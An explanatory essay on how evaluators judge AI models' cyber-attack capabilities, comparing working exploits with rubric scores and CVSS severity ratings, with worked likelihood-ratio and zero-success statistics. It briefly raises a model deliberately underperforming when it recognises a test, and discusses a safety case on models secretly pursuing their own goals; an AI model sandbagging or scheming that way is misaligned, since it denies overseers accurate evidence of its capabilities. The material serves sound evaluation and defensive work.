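# Working exploits and severity scores as evidence of dangerous AI cyber capabilities

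## Vulnerabilities, exploits and tests of dangerous AI capabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security, and an exploit is a program that does so. For most of the history of computing, writing a good exploit took rare skill, but that changed during 2026. In February, the strongest AI models could barely write exploits even in simulations with most defences switched off. By the spring, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was writing complete exploits against some of the world's most widely used software, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026).

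AI developers and the governments that oversee them have to judge how dangerous a model is, preferably before its public release. They can look at what the model did when testers asked it to attack something, or at a grade that a person, another model or a formula gave its work. Security teams have faced a similar choice over software flaws for years, since a flaw's severity score doesn't reliably predict whether attackers will exploit it.

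### From a flaw to an attack

Suppose that many websites use the same small program to shrink the photographs their users upload. Every photo file lists its dimensions near the beginning, and the program relies on those numbers without checking them. A researcher who notices the missing check in the code has only a suspicion at this point, because another part of the website may reject odd files first, or the error may be harmless. Such suspicions can be wrong even when a strong tool raises them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, and turned up one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms.

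The researcher makes a photo file with false dimensions and feeds it to the program, which crashes. That file is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program showing that a vulnerability is real and reachable. Anyone can rerun it, and testers can check the result further by running the same file on a patched copy of the program. CyberGym, which tests whether AI models can reproduce 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, counts a crash only if the patched version doesn't crash on the same input. But the crash doesn't show whether an attacker could do more than stop a website from shrinking photos. Cheng and colleagues write that a PoC shows a bug is reproducible or reachable, but an attacker may still be unable to do any harm with it.

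Next the researcher, or an attacker, modifies the file until it does more than crash the program. When the website opens it, the server runs the sender's instructions. The result is a working exploit, a program that uses a vulnerability to gain something an attacker wants. Watching it run shows that the flaw matters, at least on that version of the program with those defences in place.

Getting from the crash to the exploit is often the hard part. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of 21 flaws in an operating system's kernel, its innermost layer, and produced 8 distinct exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI tuned for security work, reproduced 1,724 Linux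 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55 percent. An earlier OpenAI model had managed 166 with the same research set-up. The lack of an exploit therefore depends partly on who tried to build one, as well as on the flaw itself.

Finally, a criminal sends the file to a real shop's website and copies its customer records. Defenders who notice will describe the vulnerability as exploited in the wild. The attack shows that somebody with a motive found the flaw worth using, which no laboratory test could have established. A lack of reported attacks is much weaker evidence that a flaw is not worth using, because it may only mean that no defender was looking, rather than that no attacker was interested.

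An attacker needs both a vulnerability and a way to exploit it, but can get either from someone else. Axios notes that most attacks target known vulnerabilities that the victims have not yet patched. Patching takes time partly because IT teams have to test a patch before they install it, and many patches require downtime. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assesses models' ability to find vulnerabilities separately from their ability to develop exploits. It judged Mythos Preview a large improvement in developing exploits, but was much less sure how much better the model was than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities, because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time.

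### How defenders label a flaw

Once the maker of the photo program hears about the flaw, the flaw normally gets a CVE, an entry with its own identifier in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Defenders then have several ways to decide how quickly to deal with it.

A severity score rates how bad a vulnerability would be if somebody exploited it. The standard one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which published its first scores in January 2021, instead estimates the probability that defenders somewhere will observe an attempt to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. The US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists only CVEs that have already been targeted in real attacks.

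The photo flaw could plausibly score above 9 on the day of its discovery, before anyone has written an exploit, because severity is scored on the assumption that the attack succeeds. On the same day, its forecast chance of exploitation might be tiny, and it would not be listed in the KEV catalog until someone had used it on a victim. Flaws with identical severity scores can also differ widely in their likelihood of exploitation. CMS's *Assessing vulnerability risks with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2023), guidance from the US agency that runs Medicare, includes a scan of a deliberately insecure practice application in which two vulnerabilities scored 9.8. Their EPSS estimates were about 1 percent and 0.08 percent, a difference of more than twelve times. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which is behind both scoring systems, warns users against assessing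 risk with CVSS alone.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation is for

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are common subjects. The people who commission these tests must decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme named Project Glasswing and held back a general release. Cheng and colleagues, who work on tests of dangerous AI capabilities at Anthropic, name the model's ability to develop exploits as one of the primary reasons. They were less worried about its ability to find complex vulnerabilities than about its ability to turn them into usable pieces and combine those into complete attacks.

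By the autumn, developers were limiting public access to their models' cyber capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which OpenAI defines partly by working exploits for previously unknown flaws in hardened systems. The company still released Astra, with stronger protections. At launch it blocked users from creating exploits and planned to open more complex work to trusted users later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

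A developer who misses a dangerous capability may give attackers a tool, while one who overestimates the danger keeps defenders from using the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Because the developer's decision is largely about safeguards, testers often switch them off first to learn what the model can do without them. The safeguards then have to be tested separately.

### Demonstrations and rubric scores

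An evaluation can demonstrate a capability directly by having the model perform the task and checking the effect. In cybersecurity, one simple check is to put a freshly generated secret on the target machine where only an intruder could read it. If the model returns the secret, it has broken in. ExploitGym, a collection of 898 real vulnerabilities, uses this kind of check.

A test can also produce a rubric score, which grades the model's output or progress against written criteria. A recent example comes from biology, where few developers would want to test a dangerous capability by having someone carry the work through. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of specialists work through scenarios with the model's help and submit reports for experts to grade. No report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, according to the system card (the safety document released with a model), which Mowshowitz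 quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Other measures from the exercise look less reassuring. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

Many cyber tests produce both kinds of result. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. A run that takes over the whole network is a demonstration. The average number of steps completed is a rubric score graded by a formula, and a model that gets halfway still receives credit.

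Evaluators have to decide which should count for more when working exploits and scores disagree, or when one is missing. A model might score well on its attack plans but never produce a working exploit, or it might break in by a route that was not on the graders' checklist. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index of cyber ability that measured performance on AISI's ranges by average steps. AISI had reported that Mythos Preview completed one of the ranges, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. But AISI had not published Mythos Preview's average, so Epoch AI had to leave out the completions, which were arguably more telling than the average.

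A score does not settle the decision either. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the company's higher threshold for biology, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have crossed it. He thinks such decisions ultimately rest on judgement.

### Rating a bug and rating a model

The security field's experience with severity scores is only partly relevant to this question, because a capability evaluation rates a model rather than a bug.

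The photo flaw is confined to particular versions of one program, and its severity hardly matters once website owners have installed the repair. It is also one of a very large number of CVEs, so researchers can score many thousands of them, later check which ones attackers used, and compare the results with the scores.

A model's capabilities have no such fixed limits, because they depend on the tools it has, how many attempts and how much computing the testers allow, and which version they test. Epoch AI traced part of the public dispute over Mythos Preview to differences between versions. Some benchmark results came from an early internal version that was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, so people who thought they disagreed were in some cases discussing different models. Frontier models are also few and have short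 histories, so it is hard to estimate from past cases how often a high score came before real harm.

Models can also show that bugs are more serious than their ratings suggest. A severity score normally rates each flaw by itself, but Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both tried Mythos Preview and noted that it could chain low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known issues were more severe than earlier reports had stated. A set of low scores may therefore understate what a capable attacker could do to the software.

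As with CVE severity scores, a rating of an AI model's potential harm can be a poor guide to what actually happens, so it should be checked against real outcomes. But the figures for CVEs don't carry over to models. If only a few percent of high-severity CVEs were ever exploited, it would not follow that only a few percent of high-scoring models were dangerous.

### Models at the end of 2026

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its newest evaluation, a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network whose design had been through a security review. The builders had planted no way in, so a model had to find an attack path itself. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol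 never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). As recently as April, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). According to the same article, the testers had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The break-ins were real, but these conditions limit what they imply about a member of the public attacking a defended company with the released version. AISI has not yet published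 results on this range for other developers' models.

Models are further from a perfect score on other tests. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, found that the average success rate on its end-to-end attack scenarios rose from 27 to 59 percent with GPT-6 Astra. It also gave Astra a set of challenges using real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and the model found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But most of the medium and hard challenges in that set remained unsolved, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any in the "Elite" class.

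## What a successful exploit proves and what a failed attempt leaves open

GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy range, so it can break into at least one network of that kind under the conditions of the test. It also failed every "Elite" challenge that Irregular set it, but that result is much harder to interpret. The challenges may be beyond the model, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools or stopped a few attempts too early.

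Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a success as a lower bound on capability, because the model can do at least that much. They argue that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers have drawn out a model's best performance.

### Arguing from success and arguing from failure

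If a reliable check confirms that a model broke into a system, the model is capable of breaking in. This conclusion can be wrong if the check had a loophole, for instance if the secret that proves entry was also in a file the model could read from outside. It can also be wrong if the test was whether the model could write an exploit and the model copied a published one. Once evaluators have ruled out these problems, no later result can overturn the conclusion. A hundred failures in a row would show that the model is unreliable, but that may not matter to an attacker who can easily retry.

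A successful exploit against one target does not by itself show how well the model would do against others. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score on a set of test questions predicts performance on more questions from that set, whereas real attacks don't come from any test set. A test can overstate a model's ability, since the model may succeed only because the testers switched off a defence. It can also understate that ability, since outside the test the model may use approaches that the testers never thought of.

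Inferring from a failed attempt that a model lacks a capability requires the stronger premise that a capable model would have succeeded in this particular test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A failed attempt directly shows only how the model performed, so the model may still have the capability.

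An attempt can fail for reasons other than the model's inability. The test may be poor. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable output, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the model's answer as reasons not to treat a single failed item as a diagnosis. The testers may also have made too few attempts. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will fail three attempts in a row 73 percent of the time. A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose. Each of these would produce the same score of zero as a real inability. Repeating the test only helps with bad luck, because a fault such as a broken tool for running the model's code would make every attempt fail.

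Security researchers knew of this problem well before they tested AI models. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a failure can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Anyone who predicts a break-in without saying when it will happen can never be proved wrong. Herley reports having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't prove the password is safe or refute a critic who insists that somebody will guess it one day. As a result, Herley writes, new attacks can always justify adding a defence, but no observation can justify removing one.

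No number of failed tests can refute the claim that a model would be dangerous with better tools, so a developer who accepted that claim as a sufficient reason to hold a model back would never release anything. Evaluators can avoid this problem by putting limits into the claim, for example that the model cannot exploit these flaws within 300 steps using this software. A test can refute this limited claim, but it is narrower than the one the developer wanted to make.

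### How far each result should move an estimate

Real tests are rarely conclusive in either direction, so it helps to measure the strength of each result as evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model has the capability, divided by its probability if the model lacks it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this ratio to safety tests. An evaluator starts with the odds that the model is dangerous and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a large ratio raises them, and a ratio near zero lowers them.

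The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 models take two tests, and that half of the models can write working exploits for well-defended software. In the demonstration test, a model has to produce such an exploit. The test's sensitivity, meaning the share of capable models that succeed, is 60 percent. Its false positive rate is 2 percent, because a few incapable models succeed by luck or through a loophole. In the other test, a model's attack plan is scored against a rubric, and the model passes if the score is high enough for the plan to count as dangerous. On this test, 85 percent of capable models pass, but so do 40 percent of incapable ones, because a plan can look convincing without working.

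| Result | Capable models (of 500) | Incapable models (of 500) | Probability that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration succeeds | 300 | 10 | 97% |
| Demonstration fails | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| Rubric pass | 425 | 200 | 68% |
| Rubric fail | 75 | 300 | 20% |

A successful demonstration is stronger evidence of danger than a rubric pass. It has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the probability that a model has the capability from 50 percent to 97 percent, while a rubric pass has a ratio of about 2 and raises it only to 68 percent. But failing the rubric is stronger evidence of safety than failing the demonstration, even though the demonstration classifies more of the 1,000 models correctly (790 against 725). Building an exploit is hard even for models that can often do it, so 200 capable models failed the demonstration, compared with 75 that failed the rubric.

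If the two tests' errors are unrelated, a working exploit with a low rubric score leaves an 88 percent probability that the model is capable. A high rubric score without an exploit leaves 46 percent, close to the evaluators' starting estimate, and failing both tests leaves 9 percent. But the errors are probably related, since a model with poor tools and little time is likely to do badly on both tests, so the true probability after two failures is probably higher than 9 percent.

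The rubric's advantage as evidence of safety depends on the sensitivity I invented for the demonstration. If better tools and more attempts raised that sensitivity from 60 to 90 percent, a failed demonstration alone would cut the probability that the model has the capability to 9 percent, making it more reassuring than a failed rubric. The starting odds also matter. If only one model in twenty had the capability, a successful demonstration would raise the probability to 61 percent rather than 97.

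Evaluators can estimate a test's sensitivity with a positive control, which means running the test on a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the test brings out the capability. Evaluators also need to know how often the test gives a positive result for acceptable models. One of Kaur's illustrations uses a red-teaming campaign, an organised attempt to provoke harmful behaviour. The campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against dangerous models and 10 percent of the time against acceptable ones, so one failure cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a ninth of their previous value. If the campaign also succeeds 85 percent of the time against acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds only to two thirds. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a test is good.

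A clean record can be strong evidence of safety when a dangerous model would fail often. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful replies to 1 percent of prompts with a safer one that gives them to 0.5 percent. If 520 prompts produce no harmful reply, the odds that this is the riskier model fall about fourteenfold. Exactly one harmful reply would still favour the safer model, because the riskier one should have produced about five. If the rates were 0.1 and 0.05 percent, a clean record over the same 520 prompts would lower the odds by less than a quarter, and one harmful reply would raise them by about half. These comparisons concern how often a model misbehaves. When the question is whether it can produce a rare output at all, Kaur gives a clean record a likelihood ratio close to 1 and a reproduced success a very large one.

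### What a run of zero successes can rule out

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs, and tested whether the models could use them to run their own code. In the standard set-up, none of the eight publicly available models ever succeeded.

A model that exploits none of 41 flaws may still have a true success rate above zero. With a 7 percent chance on each flaw, it would fail all 41 about one time in twenty, since 0.93 to the power of 41 is about 0.05. Complete failure would be even rarer at a higher rate, so 7 percent is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. In general, the bound after *n* failed attempts is the success rate *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is roughly 3 divided by *n* when *n* is above 30.

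Doctors have long used the same shortcut. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate much above 3 percent, but not one of 2 percent.

The bound is an upper limit and should not be used as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious 95 percent bound can backfire when used in a later calculation or decision, and recommends using whatever else is known about the event. Still, a 7 percent success rate could be a serious danger, because a model with that rate would produce about seven exploits from a hundred comparable flaws.

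The arithmetic also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when all 41 flaws are in one engine. If the flaws were so alike that a model could exploit either all of them or none, the 41 failures would count as only one, and the upper bound would be 95 percent. Kaur gives a standard correction for milder cases. With groups of ten similar tasks and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 41 tasks provide about as much information as 22 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 13 percent. Evaluators can also miscount the attempts. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole exchange as one trial.

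Repeated attempts at a single task support a different conclusion from single attempts at many tasks. *REIN* (2026) works through a case in which a model answers the same question 16 times and is wrong every time. With 90 percent confidence, its chance of answering that particular question correctly is at most 13.4 percent. The next question might be easy for the same model.

The tasks must also be a fair sample of the targets that worry the evaluators. V8 is unusually well defended, so a model that fails to exploit it might easily exploit the photo program described earlier. Kaur shows that a clean record on test cases places no limit on what happens in real use unless the evaluators can justify an assumption linking the two.

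Finally, the bound assumes full elicitation, meaning that the testers' prompts, tools and budget drew out the model's best performance. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked when a drug trial reports no side effects. In *ExploitBench*, GPT-5.5 failed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws in the standard set-up, but succeeded with one when Lee and Brumley ran it through its developer's own command-line tool. One success in 41 is about 2 percent, well within the bound, so the statistics were right, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier zero that the model could not do this.

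Mythos Preview succeeded with 18 of the 41 flaws in the standard set-up, which makes it a kind of positive control. A broken test is unlikely to explain the other models' failures when a more capable model succeeded this often.

### From failed tests to a claim of safety

Developers usually want to go beyond a success rate and show that releasing a model will not lead to serious harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries all use them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch one for AI based on an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. They say they don't claim such a case would be sound.

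*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers could argue from test results that an AI model can't help with cyberattacks. They begin with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's main example, an AI model helps a person without technical skills find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Developers focus on the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They then choose proxy tasks, exercises that stand in for the real attack, and set a pass mark. If the AI model scores low on these tasks, they infer that it can't provide the help.

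| Premise | How it can break |
|---|---|
| The risk models cover the attacks that matter. | Governments keep some attack methods secret, and new kinds of attack may appear after release. |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot help with the real attack. | The tasks may be unlike real attacks, or evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly. |
| The pass mark separates harmless help from dangerous help. | The volunteers whose unaided scores set the mark may be less determined than criminals. |
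| The test settings cover the ways in which attackers would use the model. | A skilled attacker may build an automated agent that achieves more than a person chatting with the model. |
| The testers got as much out of the model as the attackers could. | Attackers may have private data or unpublished methods. |

The argument holds only if all of these premises are true. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities. For example, if five independent premises were each 90 percent likely, the chance that all five were true would be only about 59 percent. If any premise is false, the model's failed attempts no longer show that it is safe, though it still might be.

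Some of the gaps are easier to close than others. Goemans and colleagues recommend a pass mark cautious enough that a model judged safe wouldn't prove dangerous if someone else got modestly better results from it. For new kinds of attack, they propose monitoring after release, with a plan to take the model offline. They acknowledge that harm might occur before anyone can respond, and that nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

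The last premise in the table is less demanding when the worry is misuse by people. As Barnett and Thiergart explain, testers then have to find only what attackers could, not everything a model can do. Testers can give themselves an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by training the model specifically for the dangerous task. They can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a well-resourced government, and they lose the advantage if somebody steals the model's weights.

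*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, which rest on tests of the dangerous act itself, from indirect ones, which rest on evidence that the model lacks a skill the act requires. An indirect argument works only if the skill really is necessary. Google DeepMind published an indirect argument for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) disputed that these skills were necessary, citing a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024 without any stealth.

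The reviewers also assessed how well DeepMind's test results supported its conclusions. They judged the support to be moderate for the claim that Gemini lacked expert-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, and only weak for the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if it was true than if it was false, which is the idea behind the likelihood ratio. They declined to publish numbers because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A tidy worked example, such as the one with 1,000 models, therefore doesn't describe what evaluators actually know.

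*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops another safety case that inherits parts of DeepMind's. The objections it lists include noisy human baselines and a comparison that reverses on two of five tasks. It concludes that many of these objections would defeat an inability argument on its own, but that they weaken the new case less because it relies mostly on controls and other safeguards. It also presents a strong argument for dropping the inability argument altogether. Developers of the most capable cyber models have little choice but to drop it, since a single working exploit refutes the claim that the model cannot build it.

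### Documenting that something did not happen

Laboratories that certify security products have a related difficulty. Common Criteria is an international standard for testing products such as firewalls and routers, and many government buyers require certification. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) studies how these evaluations fail, drawing on published records and Patel's experience as an evaluator at an accredited laboratory. Evaluators spend most of their day trying forbidden things, such as entering a wrong password or presenting a deliberately broken security certificate, and checking that the product refuses them. Patel finds that negative claims, which say that a product does not allow something, are harder to test and document than positive ones.

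The evaluator first has to create the condition that the product is supposed to guard against. A product may be supposed to shut down if its source of random numbers degrades, but nobody can cause that from outside the device, so the laboratory may have to test a specially modified version. The product then has to refuse for the right reason, since a device that rejects a broken certificate because of an unrelated error has not passed. The evaluator also has to prove all this to a reviewer. A successful encrypted connection leaves a clear record, but after a wrong password the record contains an encrypted exchange and a closed connection, with no visible reason for the closure. The reviewer therefore has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes.

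The log of a failed exploit attempt shows that the model stopped without an exploit, but it may not show why. The model may have lacked the skill or a tool it needed, or it may have misunderstood the task.

The search for unknown vulnerabilities is even harder to specify. Patel explains that the standard can prescribe a process, but no procedure guarantees that the evaluator will find a flaw nobody knows about. Many evaluations only require a search of public sources for known problems, followed by tests that assume an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment. Researchers defeated one certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. Buyers can't tell from the certificate how hard anyone looked for such an attack. Patel's experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and he makes no claim about how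 common these failures are.

One of Patel's remedies is to design products that record why they refuse something. Exploit tests can similarly record how far each attempt got. Lee and Brumley divide the path to a working exploit into 16 results that software can check automatically. A count of working exploits would give zero both to a model that never reached the flawed code and to one that stopped just short of running its own code, but evaluators should be far more worried about the second.

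## Severity scores and exploit forecasts compared with later attacks

A severity score for a software flaw is much like a rubric score for an AI model, in that a person answers set questions and a formula turns the answers into a number. Researchers who compared these scores with later attacks have usually found that a high score is weak evidence that an attack will follow. Forecasts built from records of past attacks have often done better, but how much better varies widely between studies.

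### How eight answers become a 9.8

Version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard severity score, came out in 2019. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely accepted version. To score a flaw, an assessor answers eight questions about it. Seven answers have numerical weights, and the other, Scope, determines which variant of the formula applies.

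Suppose the website described earlier lets anyone upload a photo without an account, and a malicious photo gives the attacker complete control of the server.

| Question | Answer for the photo flaw | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector: how close must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity: does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | No | 0.77 |
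| Privileges Required: does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
| User Interaction: must somebody else do something, such as open a file? | No | 0.85 |
| Scope: does the attack reach beyond the flawed component's security boundary? | No | none |
| Confidentiality: how much secret data could leak? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity: how much data could the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability: how badly could the attacker disrupt the service? | High | 0.56 |

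The top four weights describe how easy the attack is, and the formula multiplies them:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The bottom three describe the damage:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

Each further kind of damage adds less than the one before. The square bracket is 0.56 with one High answer, 0.81 with two and 0.91 with three. *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the base score as the sum of the two figures, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth, so the photo flaw's 9.76 becomes 9.8.

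A flaw gets a severity score of 9.8 if it lets an attacker take complete control of a program over the internet without a password, action by a user or conditions outside the attacker's control, and its Scope is unchanged. The score is the same whether the program runs on millions of servers or on twelve. Ties are common because the 2,592 possible sets of answers to the scoring questions produce at most 101 different scores, and assessors choose some sets far more often than others. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reports that 3,743 of 38,368 CVEs from March to December 2025, nearly one in ten, scored exactly 9.8.

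The constants in the formula have no experimental basis. NIST (2022) explains that nobody had measurements of true severity to fit the equations to, so the experts who maintain CVSS relied on their own opinions. CERT/CC (2022), a centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities and helped develop a rival system, considers any arithmetic on the answers unjustified because they are only rankings. High is worse than Low, but the ranking doesn't show how much worse, so it doesn't justify giving them the values 0.56 and 0.22.

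### Different assessors, different scores

Two people who give the same answers get the same CVSS score, so any difference between their scores comes from their answers. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each. The participants had been scoring vulnerabilities for an average of six and a half years. The researchers chose common kinds of flaw and concentrated on three questions that experienced assessors had called troublesome.

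One flaw was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs in the browser of everyone who visits. Assessors have to decide whether visiting the page counts as User Interaction. The official examples count it, but only 58 percent of participants did. Another was an Adobe Acrobat flaw that a malicious document triggers. About 60 percent called the attack local, while 40 percent called it a network attack, since a victim would probably receive the document by email. Scope caused the most trouble. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," and participants split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws that the researchers analysed for it.

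A single disputed judgment can change how urgent a flaw looks. The photo attack's score of 9.8 would become 10 if an assessor decided that the attack reached beyond the photo program's security boundary, or 8.8 if the assessor decided that it needed a victim's cooperation. The lower score would change the label from "critical" to "high".

Participants' own ratings also changed over time. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of their flaws again. The severity changed in 51 of the 118 repeat ratings, and 68 percent of these participants changed at least one. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. Participants who used the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30 percent had never read it. One participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing an attack that requires physical access because this lowered the score to a level that seemed right.

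Wunder and colleagues looked for difficult cases, so their figures probably overstate how much people disagree when scoring an average flaw. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, drew 30 flaws at random from the 100 that the CVSS designers had used to develop the standard. They gave 73 students and security professionals a short seminar on CVSS and 90 minutes to score all 30, then compared the answers with the designers'. On some questions, participants were wrong between 30 and 60 percent of the time. Most errors were only one step, such as Low instead of High, and the final scores were usually close to the designers'. The professionals did better than students with no security training, but they did better than security students only on User Interaction. Allodi and colleagues left out Scope because even the designers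 had trouble identifying its correct value.

The scores that defenders look up in public databases also conflict. The security firm VulnCheck examined almost 25,000 CVEs that both NIST and a vendor had scored, and the two scores differed for about 14,000. Some of these differences may be small, but a small difference matters when an organisation applies a fixed cut-off. For example, the payment-card industry's rules require merchants to have no vulnerabilities with a base score above 4, a threshold that Allodi and colleagues call arbitrary.

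### A case-control study of attacked flaws

A noisy score could still be useful if attackers mostly went for flaws that scored high. Allodi and Massacci (2014) tested this in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, using a method that had helped link smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Lung cancer is rare, so following healthy people until some fell ill would have taken many years. Researchers instead compared how many patients with the disease smoked with how many similar patients without it did. Attacked flaws are also rare, so Allodi and Massacci compared flaws that attackers had used with flaws that were similar in other respects, such as the software they affected. They treated a high CVSS score as the suspected risk factor, as the earlier researchers had treated smoking.

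The study combined four datasets. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, supplied about 50,000 flaws and their severity scores. The public archive Exploit-DB had a published proof of concept (PoC) for about 8,000 of them. A third dataset covered just over 100 flaws targeted by exploit kits, packages of ready-made attacks that criminals sell to each other. The fourth, from the security company Symantec, recorded attacks in the wild on about 1,300 flaws.

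Allodi and Massacci then compared rules for choosing which flaws to fix. They scored each rule by its risk reduction, which is the share of flaws meeting the rule that were exploited by attackers, minus the exploited share of the remaining flaws. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 6 or more had a risk reduction of 4 percent, which they considered no better than picking flaws at random. The figure rose to 42 percent when the rule also required a public PoC, and to 80 percent when it required a black-market exploit instead.

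When Allodi and Massacci raised the severity threshold in the best rule from 6 to 9, the risk reduction for flaws with black-market exploits fell from 80 to 24 percent. The stricter rule leaves out flaws that scored between 6 and 9 but already had exploits for sale on the black market, and attackers evidently used many of those flaws.

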